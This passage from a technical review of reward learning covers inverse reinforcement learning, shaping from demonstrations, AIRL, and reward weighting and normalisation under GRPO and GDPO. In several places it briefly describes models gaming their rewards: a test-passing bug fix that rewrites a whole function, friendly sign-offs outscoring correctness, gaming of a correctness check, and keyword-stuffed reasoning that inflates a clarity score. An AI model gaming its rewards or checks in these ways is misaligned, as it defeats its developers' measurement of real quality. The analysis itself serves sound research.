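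A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the written reward linear in the features but allows the true reward to have any form, as long as the robot can start with a prior over possible true rewards and approximately update it. The robot still has to know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how each would have made it behave.

### Using demonstrations as a potential

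A developer who has both a task reward and some demonstrations can keep the task reward as the objective and use the demonstrations only to build a potential. The demonstrations then don't have to be optimal, because adding a potential-based term can't change which policy is best.

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), gave a high potential to actions that resemble what the expert did in similar states. Similarity follows a bell curve. In one dimension, it is 1 at a demonstrated state, 0.61 at one standard deviation away, and 0.01 at three. They reported that their method learned much faster than HAT, an earlier method that extracts rules from demonstrations, and needed far fewer demonstrations.

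Several demonstrations may conflict, though, and the potential may then push the agent in different directions. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) used IRL to summarise all the demonstrations in a single linear reward. Its IRL algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment, and the paper used the algorithm's output in two ways.

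The static version uses a state's inferred reward as its potential. This only roughly approximates the ideal potential because it leaves out later rewards. The dynamic version treats the inferred reward as advice and uses Harutyunyan and colleagues' method to convert it into a changing potential.

The researchers compared these with the similarity-based potential in a maze and in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros., using ten human demonstrations for each task. In the maze, the agent lost 1 point for every step and 10 for hitting a wall. In Mario, it observed 27 variables and earned most of its points by finishing levels.

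| Potential | First maze episode | Maze total, 150 episodes | Mario total, 20,000 episodes | Mario episodes needed to beat the human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -3,730 | -152,000 | 20.1 million | 11,000 |
| Similarity-based | -324 | -160,000 | 22.3 million | 12,000 |
| IRL, static | -7,973 | -94,000 | 22.3 million | 10,000 |
| IRL, dynamic | -3,494 | -114,000 | 25.7 million | 4,000 |

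The similarity-based potential gave by far the best start in the maze, about level with the human average of -327.5. But its performance then dropped, and over the whole run it did slightly worse than no potential. Suay and colleagues attribute a similar drop in HAT to the penalty for each step, which lowers the agent's estimates for the good route until it starts trying others. The static IRL potential had the worst start but the best total. All the agents ended up with similar scores, so the choice of potential affected only their performance during learning.

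In Mario, agents shaped with the static IRL potential and the similarity-based one collected almost the same total. Only the dynamic version was clearly ahead, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that its guarantee was flawed. The demonstrations could therefore have changed the best policy in that version, although its final score was close to that of the agent without shaping.

The researchers also shortened the Mario demonstrations from 953 recorded moments each to 500 and then 100. The dynamic version learned more slowly with less data, but its final score didn't change significantly.

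The quality of the demonstrations may matter more to the choice of potential than their length. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), Suay, Brys and colleagues found on three small control tasks that a potential built from bell curves could speed up learning by capturing local detail, while one built with IRL could cope better with bad demonstrations. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) instead trains a generative model on the demonstrations to produce the potential, which steers the agent towards promising states and actions first.

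Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards*, gave the demonstrations priority over the shaping reward. In their driving example, a simple reward covers general rules such as avoiding collisions, and the demonstrations show details such as which lane to prefer. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest shaping reward among those that fit the demonstrations almost as well as possible. It needs a simulator to measure that reward.

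For a simplified version of the problem, they proved that with probability at least 1 - δ, the chance that the learned policy departs from the expert's at any point in an episode is at most

(1 / N) × ln(K / δ)

N is the number of demonstrations, and K is the number of candidate policies that score at least as well as the expert's on the shaping reward. With a million candidates, 100 demonstrations and δ at 0.05, the limit is about 17% if the shaping reward rules none of them out. If only 1,000 candidates score at least as well as the expert's policy, the limit falls to about 10%. A misleading reward can't raise the limit above 17%, because K can't exceed the total number of candidates.

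### Which assumption is cheapest to meet?

If a task has a reliable test, such as thorough unit tests for code, the easiest assumption to satisfy is that the task reward is right. The developer already has that reward. If learning is slow, they can add a potential function for shaping, and build it from demonstrations if any are available.

The test has to cover what users want. Damani and colleagues describe a bug fix that passes every test but replaces a whole function with code the programmer no longer recognises. If the only concern is the size of the edit, a program can count the changed tokens, and adding that count to the reward takes less work than collecting examples. Readability is much harder to measure, so human-written fixes are likely to be the easier source of supervision for it.

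If a task has good examples but no test, it is usually easier to assume that the examples are good than to assume that a list of components is complete. For example, Bou and colleagues used abstracts from grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, each paired with its title. Nobody had to define a good abstract or write out the reasoning behind one. A method that needs expert reasoning would take more work here, because published abstracts don't include that reasoning. A feature map is worth adding if the developer knows which properties matter and can measure them.

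If a task has neither, every assumption is hard to meet. For a robot in a small, well-understood environment, inverse reward design probably makes the easiest one to meet, which is that a hand-written reward works in the situations its designer considered. The designer doesn't have to foresee every hazard, but has to accept a cautious robot and slow planning. Language models have far too many possible responses for that kind of planning, so the developer will probably have to create new supervision. The developer could pay experts to write answers or, if people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, pay them to compare the model's answers. Cai and colleagues note that collecting such comparisons is often slow and expensive.

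## How can inverse reinforcement learning mislead the policy?

A developer who uses IRL infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The inferred reward can be wrong because many rewards fit the same behaviour, or because the developer misunderstands how the expert chose actions. In either case, the policy may seem to work during training and then fail when the environment changes.

### Rewards that fit equally well

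A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore treat finding one reward that fits as trivial and aim to recover the whole set of rewards that fit. In the three-route example, this set is small for an expert who always takes Middle, with w ranging only from 3/7 to 4/7.

Tasks with many steps leave much more freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much for an expert who maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness, with λ setting the size of the bonus. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Suppose the observer knows the environment and the exact probability π(a | s) of every action in every state. The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each state, and the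 reward

f(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) - gamma × (average of v(s') after a)

makes the expert's policy optimal. Under that reward, v(s) is the expert's expected return from s, including the bonus.

More data doesn't help because even a perfectly known policy doesn't determine the reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in total. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values v(s), which can't be inferred from the expert's behaviour.

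Now take two choices, v1 and v2, and subtract the first reward from the second. The terms with log π cancel, which leaves

gamma × (average of Φ(s') after a) - Φ(s), where Φ = v1 - v2

This is a potential-based shaping term, averaged over the next state. Since such terms leave the best policy unchanged, an observer can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether the reward contains one.

Take the earlier loop between states A and B, and suppose that a left turn at B leads to the goal and a right turn leads back to A. With gamma at 0.9 and λ at 0.1, the expert turns left about 85% of the time. Both of the following rewards produce exactly that behaviour:

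| Step | True reward | Reward with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 0 | 0 |
| Left at B | 1 | -0.02 |
| Right at B | 0 | -0.19 |

The second reward pays nothing for reaching the goal. It just charges more for the turn that the expert usually avoids.

### When the ambiguity matters

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about the reward is harmless if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also lead to the same result in the developer's application. The choice of v passes this test if the developer only wants a policy for the environment in which the expert worked, because every choice yields the expert's policy.

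Even among rewards with the same optimal policy, some can be harder to learn from than others. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) compared three such rewards on a 5-by-5 grid in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*. They trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, 500 times on each reward, for 50,000 steps per run. DQN learned faster from a specially shaped reward than from the original one. With the reward that maximum entropy IRL had produced, the policy got stuck in one state instead of reaching the goal. The shaped reward used the optimal value of every state, which a developer wouldn't normally have, so the experiment is better evidence of the problem than of a remedy.

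A change in the environment is more serious. Suppose the city rebuilds the junction at B so that the left turn leads back to A and the right turn leads to the goal. A robot that trains on the true reward, which it receives for reaching the goal by either turn, learns to go right. Under the reward with v = 0, a left turn still carries a penalty of 0.02 and a right turn 0.19. The penalties for turning left forever add up to about 0.08 after discounting, which is less than the penalty for turning right once, so the robot circles and never delivers the parcel.

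Skalse and colleagues describe another way that different rewards can fit the same behaviour, which arises when the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose a turn leads to a clear road half the time and to a traffic jam the other half. Rewards of 0 for both outcomes fit the expert's behaviour as well as +5 for the clear road and -5 for the jam, since both pairs average zero. If new traffic lights make the road clear nine times in ten, the turn is worth 0 under the first pair and 4 under the second. Any reward fits for moves that were impossible during the demonstrations, so trips recorded before a bridge opened do not limit the reward for crossing it.

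### Watching the expert in more than one setting

Demonstrations from different environments can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose the driver who takes Middle also works in a second city, where one route scores 9 for speed and 3 for safety and another scores 7 and 5. These routes tie at w = 0.5, so if the driver takes the faster one, w must be at least 0.5. This narrows the range from 3/7–4/7 to 0.5–4/7.

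Cao and colleagues proved that if two randomised experts share a reward but differ in their discount factor or in how their actions move them between states, their combined behaviour usually determines the reward up to an added constant. With 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has 400 equations and 200 unknowns, one value per state for each expert. The equations have a single solution only if the two settings differ enough. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

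A deadline can play the same role. On the last step, the value of the future is known, so the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward. The observer can then separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows by comparing late choices with earlier ones. This works only if the expert's possible actions lead through varied enough states and the observer has many complete episodes rather than one long recording.

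Most developers have demonstrations from one setting. Zhao and colleagues give guarantees for transferring a learned reward to a new environment, but only when the new environment resembles the old one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses least squares to select one representative reward and proves how accurately a finite amount of data can estimate it. This makes the estimate well defined, but the representative reward may still differ from the expert's actual reward.

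### AIRL and the attempt to remove shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get a transferable reward from a single environment. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

As in VARL, D estimates the probability that a step came from the expert. The policy trains on log D - log(1 - D), which simplifies to f - log π(a | s), so f acts as the reward and -log π(a | s) is the bonus for randomness.

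If f can be any function of the state and action, it ends up equal to the log-probability of the expert's action. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with λ = 1 and v = 0, the same kind of reward that made the robot go in circles. This reward is enough to imitate the expert, but the reward for each action depends on how likely the expert was to take it in the old environment.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts, each with its own neural network:

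f(s, a, s') = g(s) + gamma × h(s') - h(s)

The part with h has the form of a shaping term, so it can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in the reward. After training, the developer keeps g and discards h. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, each action leads to a single next state, and the environment is "decomposable".

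Decomposability means that all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The loop example fails this condition because B can be reached only from A, and A leads nowhere else. Raising the reward at A by 0.9 and lowering the reward at B by 1 therefore gives another reward that fits the demonstrations, since the loss at B comes one step later and, after discounting, exactly cancels the gain at A. If the city later adds a parking space at A, a robot with this reward will park there and collect 0.9 per step forever. If the expert had been able to wait at any state during the demonstrations, its refusal to wait at A would have ruled this reward out.

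Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the expert's actions must be able to do. An expert with only one action reveals nothing about its reward, even if random transitions can move it from any state to any other. They proved that decomposability is the right condition if transitions are deterministic, or if each state offers at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

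The added constant calls for more caution than the proofs suggest. It makes no difference in a task that never ends, the setting Cao and colleagues analyse. But in the loop example, adding 0.2 to the reward at every step made circling better than reaching the goal.

### How well AIRL rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on the learned reward did as well as possible after they changed all the transitions. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the policy trained on it did only slightly better than choosing at random.

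They then used two simulated control tasks. In the first, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze by going left round a wall, but in the test it had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on the action favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

In the second task, the four-legged Ant robot learned to run forwards. It was then tested with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is another adversarial IRL method, whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

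| Method | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | -43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | -44.8 |
| GAIL, with its old policy | -58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the robot learned a new gait, in which it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. But it scored less than half the score achieved with the true reward. The GAIL row isn't a test of a learned reward, because the researchers transferred GAIL's policy without retraining it.

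Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, another standard task, which involves a running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. A developer may therefore have to give up some performance in the original environment for a better chance of transfer. A state-only reward also can't express some goals. For example, a delivery company that cares about fuel needs a reward that depends on how hard the robot accelerates as well as where it is.

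Randomness in the environment can also mislead the policy. The term h(s') uses whichever next state occurs, so the same turn can look good if it leads to a clear road and bad if it leads to a jam. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, instead learn a model of the environment and use the average of h over the states it predicts. They report better results than existing methods in random environments and similar results in deterministic ones. However, larger errors in the learned model make the average less accurate and weaken their guarantee.

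### When the model of the driver is wrong

So far, the observer has known how the expert's choices relate to the expert's goals. Suppose a driver gives speed a weight of w = 0.7. Fast then scores 7.6, Middle 6.7 and Slow 4.8, so the driver would normally take Fast. But Fast is closed on the day of the recording, so the driver takes Middle.

An IRL method that doesn't account for the closure infers that w lies between 3/7 and 4/7, and the margin rule picks 0.5. When the road reopens, the robot keeps taking Middle and loses 0.9 on every delivery by the driver's own standard.

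More recordings from closed days don't correct the mistake, because they all show the same choice. Recordings from open days help only in part. If Fast is closed half the time, the driver takes Fast on half the trips and Middle on the other half. Maximum entropy IRL can attribute the trips on Middle only to preference and chance, so it models the driver as indifferent between the two routes, and its weights move towards w = 4/7, where the routes tie.

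A method that accounts for the closure compares only Middle with Slow and infers that w is at least 3/7, a range that includes the true value, 0.7. The margin rule then picks w = 1, which overstates how much the driver cares about speed but sends the robot down Fast once the road reopens.

### Which errors can IRL tolerate?

Skalse and Abate have written several papers, including *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on misspecification, a mismatch between the expert and the model that the IRL method assumes. Cao and colleagues' formula and a small example show that some mismatches do far more damage than others.

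A wrong value of λ, which controls how random the expert is, does little harm by itself. If the true λ is 0.1 and the method assumes 0.2, doubling v as well doubles every reward in the formula, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The scale matters only when the developer combines the learned reward with another term, such as a task reward or a KL penalty, because the learned reward then counts twice as much as it should.

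Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the preference that inverse reinforcement learning infers. Suppose a courier can deliver to a customer next door for a reward of 5, or to one five steps further away for a reward of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second delivery is worth 8 × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7, so the courier goes next door. A method that assumes no discounting infers that the first delivery's reward is at least as high as the second's. A robot trained on the inferred rewards may then choose the delivery worth 5 even when both customers are equally far away.

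The error about the closed road is an error about the environment, and it also changed which route came out best. A developer can often check such facts, for instance by comparing the recordings with road-closure records. Checking what the driver believed is harder. If the driver took Middle only because of a false rumour that Fast was closed, the records would show nothing unusual.

### Can behaviour separate goals from irrationality?

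Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a method can't learn both an expert's reward and the expert's errors from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

They split a person into a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour. A planner can be perfectly rational, biased or perverse. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward at all. Here are four explanations of a driver who always takes Middle:

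| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | Routes that maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and safety, equally | Takes the best route | Middle |
| Nothing | Takes Middle regardless | All three |
| To be on Middle | Takes the best route | Middle |
| To avoid Middle | Takes the worst route | Fast and Slow |

All four predict the same trips. Watching the driver in more cities wouldn't distinguish them either, because the last three can be rewritten to match whatever the driver does there. The ambiguity in v is different, because a second environment can often remove it.

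Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. If behaviour can't rule out any reward, that one could be the true reward, and the consequences could be severe.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the last three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any such program can also be run to produce the policy. A few more lines then turn the policy into one of those three explanations, for example by giving a reward of 1 whenever the driver's action matches the policy. The programs for these three are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any explanation.

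The explanation that people would consider correct can be changed in a similar way. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it produces the same behaviour, with a program about as long. But a robot that maximises the new reward does the opposite of what the person wants.

In the second half of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that the correct explanation is much longer than the shortest one. They point out that it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the correct explanation seems to need information that the behaviour doesn't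 contain.

The claim that simplicity can't identify a person's real goals and biases is the weaker half of the argument. A person's behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so any program that reproduces it will be long, and the one with the right goals and biases might still be the shortest. The same reasoning would also apply to ordinary science. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that simply lists every event, but few people take this as a reason to doubt that simplicity helps in finding real laws.

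The sign reversal is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how long the correct explanation is. A strict preference for shorter programs might favour one version by a few characters, but that version could be the wrong one. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use either explanation, whereas a robot has to separate the part of the explanation it should pursue from the part it should improve on.

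Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or rationality, which observation can't supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else has made a mistake. Existing IRL methods already make the strong assumption that the expert is optimal apart from random noise. This seems reasonable for route choice, because commuters have practised and get quick feedback. It is much less reasonable for decisions that people rarely face or find difficult, and the developer can't use demonstrations of those decisions to check it.

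### Mistakes copied as goals

Maximum entropy IRL can handle occasional, varied mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes in the same direction mislead it.

Suppose a driver values speed and safety equally, but an outdated satnav sometimes sends this driver along Slow. The first row shows the driver's choices without the satnav:

| Trips out of ten on Fast, Middle and Slow | Inferred w | Route with the highest reward |
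|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 1 | 0.50 | Middle |
| 1, 6, 3 | 0.47 | Middle |
| 1, 3, 6 | 0.18 | Slow |

If the driver makes the detour on three trips in ten, a robot that always takes the best route under the learned reward is unaffected by the satnav's error. But a robot that copies the driver's route probabilities makes the same detour on 30% of its trips. If the driver makes the detour on six trips in ten, the method infers that the driver cares mostly about safety, and the robot will then favour safer routes everywhere, including in cities where the satnav works.

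*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes AIRL as less sensitive to suboptimal demonstrations. AIRL's original derivation gives little reason to expect this, because it assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. If most experts make the same error, a discriminator learns that the error is typical of experts.

Independent checks can catch some of these errors, but only the ones they test for. Under Damani and colleagues' combined reward, for example, a response that fails the test gets no reward, even if it repeats a mistake that human experts often make.

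### Discriminators that learn surface cues

Any feature that distinguishes the expert's output from the policy's can raise a discriminator's reward, even if it is unrelated to quality. In the maze experiment, the learned rewards that could depend on actions favoured the expert's route, although the aim was to reach the goal.

A made-up example with written answers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 95% of the experts' answers are correct and 60% end with a friendly sign-off. For the model, the figures are 80% and 5%. If the two properties are independent, the best possible discriminator gives each answer an AIRL-style reward equal to the logarithm of how much more common such answers are among the experts:

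| Answer | With a sign-off | Without a sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.66 | -0.69 |
| Wrong | 1.10 | -2.25 |

A wrong answer with a sign-off gets a higher reward than a correct answer without one, because the sign-off adds 3.35 and correctness adds only 1.56. The sign-off is also much easier to learn.

The outcome depends on whether the developer keeps updating the discriminator. If the reward is refitted during training, the sign-off stops raising it once the model uses the sign-off as often as the experts do, and correctness is then the only difference left between the model's responses and theirs. If the reward is frozen at the start, the sign-off adds 3.35 to it throughout training, so the model will add the sign-off to nearly every response. Experiments described later show that response length can act as a cue in the same way.

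Refitting doesn't help with a cue that the policy can't imitate, such as a sensor artefact that appears only in the human recordings. The discriminator can then tell the recordings from the policy's behaviour almost perfectly without assessing the quality of the behaviour, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. Overfitting has a similar effect. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations per task and found that GAN-GCL's discriminator, which used whole trajectories, easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal. GAN-GCL was ineffective on all but the simplest of their four imitation tasks.

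Developers can leave known cues out of the discriminator's feature map, but they have to notice the cues first. They can also remove useful evidence. If friendliness is part of what makes the experts' answers good, leaving out the sign-off gives the discriminator less evidence of friendliness.

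## How can adjusting a fixed reward mislead the policy?

A developer who writes the reward by hand doesn't have to work out what an expert wanted. But the reward can still measure the wrong thing, and changing its weights can add new errors.

### Faulty components

Suppose the delivery robot gains a fourth route, Quay, which runs along the harbour and often floods. Quay scores 10 for speed and should score 1 for safety, but a faulty sensor reports 9. Its reward is then

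w × 10 + (1 - w) × 9 = 9 + w

At w = 0.5, Quay earns 9.5 and Middle earns 6.5. Quay has the highest reward at every w between 0 and 1, and ties with Slow at w = 0 and with Fast at w = 1. With a working sensor, Quay would earn 5.5 at w = 0.5, the lowest reward of the four.

A rule that changes the weights automatically can't detect the problem if it relies on the same sensor. For example, a Lagrange multiplier can raise the weight on safety whenever average safety falls below 5. Because the sensor reports 9, the multiplier drops to zero and the robot trains on speed alone. Potential-based shaping doesn't help either, because it leaves the best route unchanged.

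Changing a weight does help when the developer can do without the faulty component. Setting the bonus to zero would have stopped the simulated bicycle from circling to collect it. But a delivery company can't drop the safety component. A developer training a model to program can't drop the correctness check either, even though models can learn to game it, as the Countdown-Code experiments described later show.

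With IRL, a fault like this can show up as a poor fit. Suppose a driver who knows about the floods always takes Middle. If the weights on speed and safety are a and b, Quay scores 3a + 3b higher than Middle, so no non-negative weights explain the driver's choice unless both are zero, which would explain any choice.

Maximum entropy IRL would give speed and safety weights of about -0.16 each, penalising both. Its policy would still take Middle on only 27% of trips. If the developer ruled out negative weights, both weights would be zero and the policy would take each route a quarter of the time. Either result suggests that a feature is wrong or missing. If the developer adds flood risk to the feature map and keeps the other weights at 0.5, any penalty above 3 for Quay explains the driver's behaviour.

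The poor fit doesn't identify the missing feature, though, and the driver may not have known that Quay existed. A neural network may also hide the problem by learning a low reward for Quay itself. The robot would then avoid Quay but learn nothing about floods on other roads.

### Weights that don't reflect importance

The gradient rule from Lu and colleagues favours reward components that have large gradients or that improve the others, and these may not be the ones that matter most. One of their tasks, SafeSQL, rewards database queries for returning the right results and for resisting injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in ordinary input.

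Suppose a model's queries are correct half the time and secure 99.9% of the time, and correctness and security each depend on a separate parameter, the log-odds of success. The gradient for each component is then p × (1 - p), where p is its success rate, which gives 0.25 for correctness and 0.001 for security. Because the parameters are separate, each component's influence is the square of its gradient, or 0.0625 for correctness and 0.000001 for security. If η/μ is 0.1, a hundred updates at these influences would cut the weight on security from 0.5 to 0.35, regardless of how much the developer cares about security.

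The rule can do more harm when components conflict. If the gradients are (2, 0) for correctness and (-0.5, 0.5) for security, the influences are 3 and -0.5. The rule reduces the weight on security because improving it would reduce correctness too much, even though security may need protection in this situation.

These numbers illustrate a risk, although the rule gave better trade-offs than fixed weights on SafeSQL. In Lu and colleagues' main mathematics experiment, most of the weight that conciseness lost went to accuracy, which they describe as the harder objective. Most users would also put accuracy first, so the harder objective happened to be the more important one in that case.

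A rule based on validation scores can also mislead the policy if a score is flawed. The hypervolume method uses held-out problems, which guard against memorised answers but not against this. For example, its clarity component checks for words such as "first" and "second". Suppose a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a conciseness score of 0.5 learns to scatter these words through muddled reasoning, raising its clarity score from 0.5 to 1. If the earlier model was the only one on the Pareto front, this adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the hypervolume. The method then multiplies the next step's rewards by 0.80 instead of 0.50, even though the reasoning is still muddled.

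Even real progress on the validation set may be a poor guide to how strongly to update the policy. Under REINFORCE, the run with equal weights received larger multipliers than the other two but did worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overly aggressive updates.

A developer can limit these problems by fixing part of the objective in advance. If the developer sets a 99% target for security, a Lagrange multiplier raises the weight on security whenever the model falls short, however small the gradient is. A simpler option is to set a minimum weight. The hypervolume method keeps the weights in the exact ratios a person set. All three require someone to decide what matters, which the gradient rule was designed to avoid.

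Weights set by a person don't always have the intended effect either. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. The model earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier to learn, so they cut its weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 to make correctness the priority. When they trained with GRPO, these cuts changed the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a difficult competition, by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

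Awarding the point for length only when the answer is correct worked better. A short wrong answer had earned 1, the same as a long correct one, but now earns nothing. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight on length had a more predictable effect under the new reward.

### Rewards that change during training

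Two training runs can finish with the same weights and still produce different policies. Suppose w stays at 0.6 until the robot takes Fast 98% of the time and each of the other two original routes 1% of the time. The developer then lowers w to 0.5, which makes Middle the best of the three. Under a basic policy gradient, the robot's score for Middle initially rises at a rate of

0.01 × (6.5 - 6.005) ≈ 0.005

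If the robot had been taking each route a third of the time, the rate would have been about 0.11, or 22 times faster. The robot rarely tries Middle, so it has little chance to learn that Middle is now better. If training ends soon after the change, the robot will take Fast, even though Middle scores highest under the final weights.

The weights can depend on their own history too. Lu and colleagues show that each final weight under their gradient rule is proportional to

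(starting weight) × exp(sum of step size × influence over all updates)

Suppose accuracy and clarity start with equal weights, and these sums reach 2 for accuracy and 1 for clarity. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. If accuracy reaches its ceiling, its influence falls to about zero, but its weight stays at 0.73 until clarity's sum grows. The step sizes shrink during training, so clarity's sum may never catch up. The method can therefore keep a high weight on a component that has stopped improving, even though it was meant to prevent this.

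Rewards stored before w changes can mislead the learner, as they can when potentials change. Suppose the software recorded a trip on Slow when w was 0.4 and saved only the total reward, 6.6. If w is then raised to 0.5, a new trip on Middle earns 6.5, so the learner ranks Slow higher even though Slow is now worth only 6. The developer can avoid this by storing speed and safety separately and recalculating the total whenever w changes.

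Old value estimates are harder to correct than old stored rewards. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the policy's future reward. The critic learns partly from its own predictions for later states, so an old weight can still affect its estimates after the software has updated every stored reward. One solution is to predict the future reward from each component separately and combine the predictions using the current weights. GRPO largely avoids outdated rewards and value estimates because it normally trains on recent responses and has no critic.

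Bahrpeyma says the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stably the policy learns is unresolved. A cautious developer could change the reward weights slowly and hold them fixed for the last part of training, so the policy has time to adapt to its final reward.

### How normalisation changes the effective weights

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the hypervolume bonus, can also hide differences between rewards. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt and can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages (the normalised rewards that GRPO trains on) are

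(0 - 0.5) / 0.7071 = -0.7071 and (1 - 0.5) / 0.7071 = 0.7071

If the totals are 0 and 2, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the second case should produce a stronger update, because the better answer satisfies both requirements instead of one.

The same arithmetic can cancel a weight that the developer chose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns 0.1. On one prompt, the model gives a correct answer and a wrong one that are equally well formatted, so their rewards differ by 1. On another, both answers are correct but only one has the right format, so their rewards differ by 0.1. Both prompts give advantages of ±0.7071, and lowering the weight on format to 0.01 would not change the advantages on the second. As the model learns to answer most prompts correctly, more of them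 will look like the second, and format will have a growing effect on training.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on safe trajectory planning, describes this as a hidden weight on each group of responses, equal to one over the standard deviation. The components keep their relative weights within a group, but the hidden weight differs between groups, which can distort training if a developer has used the size of each reward to express its priority.

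Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each component separately and then adds the results. In the first example, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch but preserves this difference.

GDPO divides each component by its own standard deviation, which creates a new set of hidden weights. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt. Eight are correct, 15 are short, and the only long answer is correct. The table gives the advantages before GDPO's final rescaling.

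| Answer | Number of answers | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | 1 | -0.85 | -0.72 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 | -0.85 | -2.78 |

GRPO treats a wrong short answer and a correct long one alike. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that, in general, adding rewards before normalising them hides which components produced the total. GDPO separates the two answers, but it pushes the model away from the correct one much more strongly. Almost every answer is short, so length has a small standard deviation and ends up with about twice the effective weight of correctness.

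*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises a similar concern about caregiver agents, for which safety would be one of five separately normalised components. An unsafe attempt that scores 8 towards its goal could have a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

GDPO can also miss differences that it is supposed to preserve. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers. One reward component scores them 1, 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They state that GDPO does give one, but after normalisation the two components are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

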